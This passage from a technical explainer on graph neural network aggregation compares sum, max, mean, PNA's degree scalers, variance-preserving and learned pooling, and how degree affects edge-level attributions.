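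A max readout has a similar problem, because no gradient reaches a node that doesn't have the largest value in any channel. This may be why a gradient-guided attack did less damage than the random one to max readouts on two of Ennadir and colleagues' eight datasets. That never happened with sum or mean readouts. The reliable way to test a new edge in a max network is to add it at full weight and run the network again.

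## Combining aggregators and damping growth with the number of neighbours

Max pooling suits the infection rule and sum pooling suits molecular weight, but with a real network we may not know in advance which one suits the task. One option is to compute several aggregates at every node and have the network learn how to use them. Another is to keep a sum but make it grow more slowly with the number of neighbours. Principal Neighbourhood Aggregation (PNA), introduced in *Principal Neighbourhood Aggregation for Graph Nets* (Corso, Cavalleri and colleagues, 2020), does both.

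### Four aggregators and three scalers

PNA computes the mean, maximum, minimum and standard deviation of the incoming messages in every channel. Each can separate neighbourhoods for which the other three are identical. For example, the messages 8, 4, 4, 0 and the messages 8, 6, 2, 0 have the same mean, maximum and minimum, but their standard deviations are 2.83 and 3.16. Corso and colleagues prove that telling apart all sets of $n$ real numbers takes at least $n$ continuous aggregators, so these four can't tell apart all neighbourhoods of five or more nodes.

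None of the four changes when every neighbour is copied. To bring the count back in, PNA multiplies them by a scaler, a function of the degree $d$:

$$S(d, \alpha) = \left(\frac{\log(d+1)}{\delta}\right)^{\alpha}$$

Here $\delta$ is the average of $\log(d+1)$ over the training data, so the fraction is close to 1 for a node of typical degree. PNA uses three values of the exponent $\alpha$ side by side. At nodes with many neighbours, $\alpha = 1$ amplifies the result and $\alpha = -1$ shrinks it, while $\alpha = 0$ leaves it unchanged at any node. Four aggregators with three scalers give twelve numbers per channel, which go into the update function together with the node's own vector.

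Only the four unscaled numbers are insensitive to duplicate neighbours, as max pooling is. Duplicating a neighbour raises the amplified maximum, even though the maximum itself stays the same.

### From 5 neighbours to 20

A sum is the mean multiplied by the degree $d$. Corso and colleagues chose a logarithmic scaler instead, to limit how much the growth compounds from layer to layer. *GNN-VPA* (Schneckenreiter, Freinschlag and colleagues, 2024) proposes a different compromise, variance-preserving aggregation, which divides the sum by $\sqrt{d}$.

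Suppose that every node's degree rises from 5 to 20, all messages are identical, and each layer passes on any increase in proportion. The logarithmic scaler then grows by a factor of $\log 21 / \log 6 \approx 1.7$ per layer, whatever $\delta$ is. The last column gives the number of identical sick neighbours at which the prediction becomes wrong for the invented immune person from earlier, whose immunity contributes −2 to the score and whose first sick neighbour adds 0.3.

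| Aggregator | Growth, one layer | Growth, three layers | What it keeps of the count | Immune person misclassified at |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sum | 4 | 64 | All of it, in proportion | 7 |
| Sum divided by $\sqrt{d}$ | 2 | 8 | All of it, compressed | 45 |
| Mean with logarithmic scaler | 1.7 | 4.9 | All of it, compressed further | 101 |
| Mean or max | 1 | 1 | Nothing | Never |

Damping postpones the error but doesn't remove it.

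Both papers prove that their aggregator can distinguish everything a sum can, if neighbourhoods have a limited size and the possible features are countable. In practice, the differences between large neighbourhoods become small. Going from 100 neighbours to 101 raises the sum by 1%, the sum divided by $\sqrt{d}$ by 0.5%, and the logarithmic scaler by 0.2%. A network that has to predict a total would have to undo the root or the logarithm, and ReLU networks extrapolate such curves badly. A plain sum is therefore the safer choice for a property like molecular weight.

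Dividing the sum of $d$ messages by $\sqrt{d}$ is called "variance-preserving" because the result has variance 1 at every degree if the messages are independent, rather than identical, with a mean of 0 and a variance of 1. Under the same assumptions, the plain sum has variance $d$ and the mean of the messages has variance $1/d$. These assumptions describe an untrained network reasonably well. After a ReLU, though, messages are never negative, so their average is above zero and the scaled sum grows with the degree again.

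### How well the designs work

Corso and colleagues tested PNA on six graph theory tasks, such as finding each node's distance from a source and deciding whether a graph is connected. In the main experiment, on graphs of 15 to 50 nodes, PNA's typical squared error was 0.0007, compared with 0.0017 without the scalers and about 0.003 for networks that used only sum or only max.

They then trained on graphs of 15 to 25 nodes and tested on graphs of 20 to 50. Compared with always predicting the training average, the errors of all the networks rose with graph size, and in some networks the values exploded. PNA was the most accurate at every size, and max was the best single aggregator. Larger graphs also got more layers, so the result doesn't show how much the scalers help with larger neighbourhoods alone.

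Two standard benchmarks show the effect of the scalers more clearly. Atoms in ZINC's molecules have different numbers of neighbours, while every node in the graphs made from CIFAR10 images has eight.

| Aggregation | ZINC, error | CIFAR10, accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Sum | 0.381 | 65.4% |
| Max | 0.468 | 69.7% |
| PNA without scalers | 0.413 | 70.5% |
| PNA | 0.320 | 70.2% |

On the molecules, combining four aggregators without scalers did worse than a plain sum, but adding the scalers put PNA ahead. On the images, where the degree carries no information, the scalers made almost no difference. However, PNA is not a safe default, because it scored 9 to 16 percentage points below the best single aggregator on three citation datasets in the 2026 benchmark by Sharma and Sharma.

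Schneckenreiter and colleagues compared aggregators in GIN on nine graph-classification datasets. On the five social datasets, where all nodes had identical features, dividing the sum by $\sqrt{d}$ gave an average accuracy of 67.9%, against 65.5% for the plain sum, 41.0% for max and 37.2% for the mean. On the four datasets of molecules and proteins, it averaged 75.3% against 74.1% for the plain sum, although the plain sum was slightly ahead on three of the four. None of these tests used larger graphs than training did.

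A sum can also be damped after training. Najafgholizadeh and Afsharchi did this to the 25 sum networks, across both training procedures, that had failed at breadth-first search on chains of cliques. They replaced the sum of the neighbours' vectors with five times their mean, because the median number of neighbours in training was five. This made 15 of the 25 exact, but it broke one of the 21 networks that had worked. The networks also summed a second input, the neighbours' "reached" marks. With both sums rescaled, 8 of the 25 still failed, so the larger number of neighbours can't be the only cause of the failures.

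Wittig and colleagues' learning guarantee for graphs of every size also holds for networks that combine a mean or normalised sum with a max or min. It seems to exclude PNA's amplifying scaler for the same reason it excludes the plain sum, since $\log(d+1)$ also has no upper limit.

### Learning which aggregator to use

PNA computes a fixed menu of aggregates. Ko, Kwon and colleagues (2021), in *Learning to Pool in Graph Neural Networks for Extrapolation*, instead made the aggregator itself adjustable. For $n$ non-negative messages in a channel, their function is

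$$\frac{1}{n^{q}}\Big(\sum_{i=1}^{n} m_i^{\,p}\Big)^{1/p}$$

and training sets $p$ and $q$ along with the network's weights. With $p = 1$, it is a sum if $q = 0$ and a mean if $q = 1$. With $q = 0$, it is the $L_p$-norm from the repairs for max pooling, which also approaches the minimum when $p$ is very negative. Variance-preserving aggregation is the case $p = 1$, $q = 1/2$.

When all messages are identical, the result is the message times $n^{1/p - q}$, so going from 5 neighbours to 20 multiplies it by $4^{1/p - q}$. If training moves the aggregator towards a maximum but stops at $p = 10$, with $q = 0$, the same increase in neighbours still raises the output by 15% per layer, or 52% over three layers.

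For finding a graph's largest degree, training led to a sum over neighbours and a max over nodes, the combination that the task needs and that Xu and colleagues had proved to extrapolate. The learned $p$ settled near 1 for the neighbours and became large for the readout, with $q$ near 0 in both. Because the learned version only approximates this combination, it was less accurate on larger test graphs, with errors of 2% to 3% for four types of graph and 31% for ladders. The fixed combination was never off by more than 0.1%. For shortest paths, the learned version was again less accurate than the fixed choice, with an error of 0.33 compared with 0.14 for min pooling, although max (0.76) and sum (1.32) were much worse.

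Learned pooling was most useful where no standard aggregator fits. One task was to add up the reciprocals of all the node degrees in a graph and return the reciprocal of that total, which corresponds to $p = -1$ in the readout. All 16 combinations of sum, mean, max and min failed. The error with learned pooling was below 3% on four types of graph and was 15% on trees.

The function is undefined at $p = 0$, so Ko and colleagues trained it with a positive $p$ in half the channels and a negative $p$ in the other half. They also capped $p$ at 50 and gave it a larger learning rate than $q$, because $q$ affects the output much more strongly.

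### Where in a layer to scale by degree

Many networks apply LayerNorm, which shifts and rescales each node's vector so that its entries average 0 and have a fixed spread. The vectors (1, 2, 3) and (4, 8, 12) both become about (−1.22, 0, 1.22). Tomar and Das (2026) point out in *Placing Degree Scales After LayerNorm* that LayerNorm therefore removes a degree-scaling factor that multiplies a node's whole vector, unless the factor is applied after LayerNorm.

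They tested this with a factor proportional to $1/\sqrt{d}$ in graph attention networks that select nodes, such as the people from whom a message would spread furthest. The factor changed the results by between −0.4% and +0.6% when applied before LayerNorm, but improved them by 3.5%, 2.5% and 5.6% on three tasks at the largest graph size when applied after it. These graphs were all synthetic, and the factor gave no gain on the one real dataset, a protein benchmark for classifying whole graphs.

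There was no further gain in a PNA network either, probably because PNA puts scaled and unscaled numbers side by side. The degree therefore changes their proportions, and LayerNorm preserves those proportions.

LayerNorm stops an ordinary sum from exploding, but the result still depends on the number of neighbours. If a layer normalises the node's own vector plus $d$ copies of a message, the node's own share of the result shrinks as $d$ grows. For example, the signal that a person is immune would weaken as the number of sick neighbours increased.

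### Attributions that leave out the count

Scalers and means create a problem for explanations because both depend on the degree, which the software computes from the list of edges. A gradient with respect to the neighbours' features therefore treats the degree as a constant, even though removing a neighbour changes it.

Suppose that neighbours A, B, C and D send the messages 8, 4, 4 and 0, and let $\delta = \log 5$, so that the scaler is 1 for four neighbours. For each neighbour, the table compares the gradient multiplied by the message with the drop in the output from removing that neighbour's edge.

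| Aggregator | Output | Gradient × input (A, B, C, D) | Removal (A, B, C, D) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sum | 16 | 8, 4, 4, 0 | 8, 4, 4, 0 |
| Mean | 4 | 2, 1, 1, 0 | 1.33, 0, 0, −1.33 |
| Mean with logarithmic scaler | 4 | 2, 1, 1, 0 | 1.70, 0.55, 0.55, −0.59 |
| Sum divided by $\sqrt{d}$ | 8 | 4, 2, 2, 0 | 3.38, 1.07, 1.07, −1.24 |
| Max | 8 | 8, 0, 0, 0 | 4, 0, 0, 0 |
| Max with logarithmic scaler | 8 | 8, 0, 0, 0 | 4.55, 1.11, 1.11, 1.11 |

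D's message is 0, so gradient times input gives it 0. Yet with a mean, D's presence lowers the output by 1.33, as much as A's raises it. For a mean, the gradient misses a term equal to the average of the other messages divided by $d$. In the last row, A's message is larger than those of B, C and D, but removing any of those three still lowers the output by 1.11, only because the number of neighbours falls from four to three.

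In *What Does It Mean to Remove an Edge?*, Di Mauro, Grassia and Mangioni (2026) compare deleting an edge, which changes the degree, with silencing it, which only sets its message to 0. These two kinds of removal gave different scores in the earlier example of mean pooling with two sick neighbours. For a mean, silencing gives exactly the gradient-times-input numbers above. Di Mauro et al. prove that the two operations always agree in a network that only sums messages with fixed coefficients, such as GIN. In untrained GraphSAGE networks on a small graph, the largest difference between the two was 0.41 with mean pooling and zero with sum pooling.

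The choice between deleting and silencing edges affects which explanation looks better. Di Mauro and colleagues ranked edges with one method based on deletion and another based on silencing, then scored both rankings with both operations. They tested 11 combinations of a dataset and a network that either normalises by degree or uses attention. In these networks, removing one neighbour also changes the weights of the rest. In nine of the 11 combinations, each ranking scored higher on the test that used the same operation as its ranking method.

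Deletion suits questions about what would happen if a contact had never taken place, while silencing suits questions about what one message contributed. *Interpreting Graph Neural Networks for NLP With Differentiable Edge Masking* (2020) avoids deletion because many edges may matter only for normalisation, and a network can become unstable at degrees far below those in training. Its method instead keeps the edges and replaces messages with a learned baseline. *Amortised Post-Hoc Explanation with Exact Preservation for Dynamic Graph Anomaly Detectors* (2026) computes degrees on the full graph, so its scores also hold the number of neighbours fixed. The PyTorch Geometric version of GNNExplainer likewise applies its mask after normalisation. Such scores are not predictions of what cutting an edge would do.

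A gradient can account for the number of neighbours if each edge has a weight that enters both the total and the degree. For the mean in the example, the gradients with respect to these weights are 1, 0, 0 and −1, which have the same signs and proportions as the effects of removal.

In a PNA network, it is best to report the max and mean channels separately. If the score is the mean plus the maximum, gradient times input gives A 10, of which 8 comes from the maximum and 2 from the mean. If another neighbour tied with A for the maximum, A could lose the 8 but would keep the 2. The aggregates enter the update function as separate inputs, so an explanation method can record how much relevance reaches each one before passing it back to the neighbours.

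For the max channels, the report should name the winner and the runner-up. For the mean channels, it should give each group's average and size, as in the infection example. The effect of the count is the difference between deleting a neighbour and silencing it, which means setting its message to 0. For D under the scaled mean, deletion gives −0.59 and silencing gives 0. This comparison fails in PNA's min channels when all messages are positive, because the silenced message becomes the new minimum, so only deletion makes sense there.
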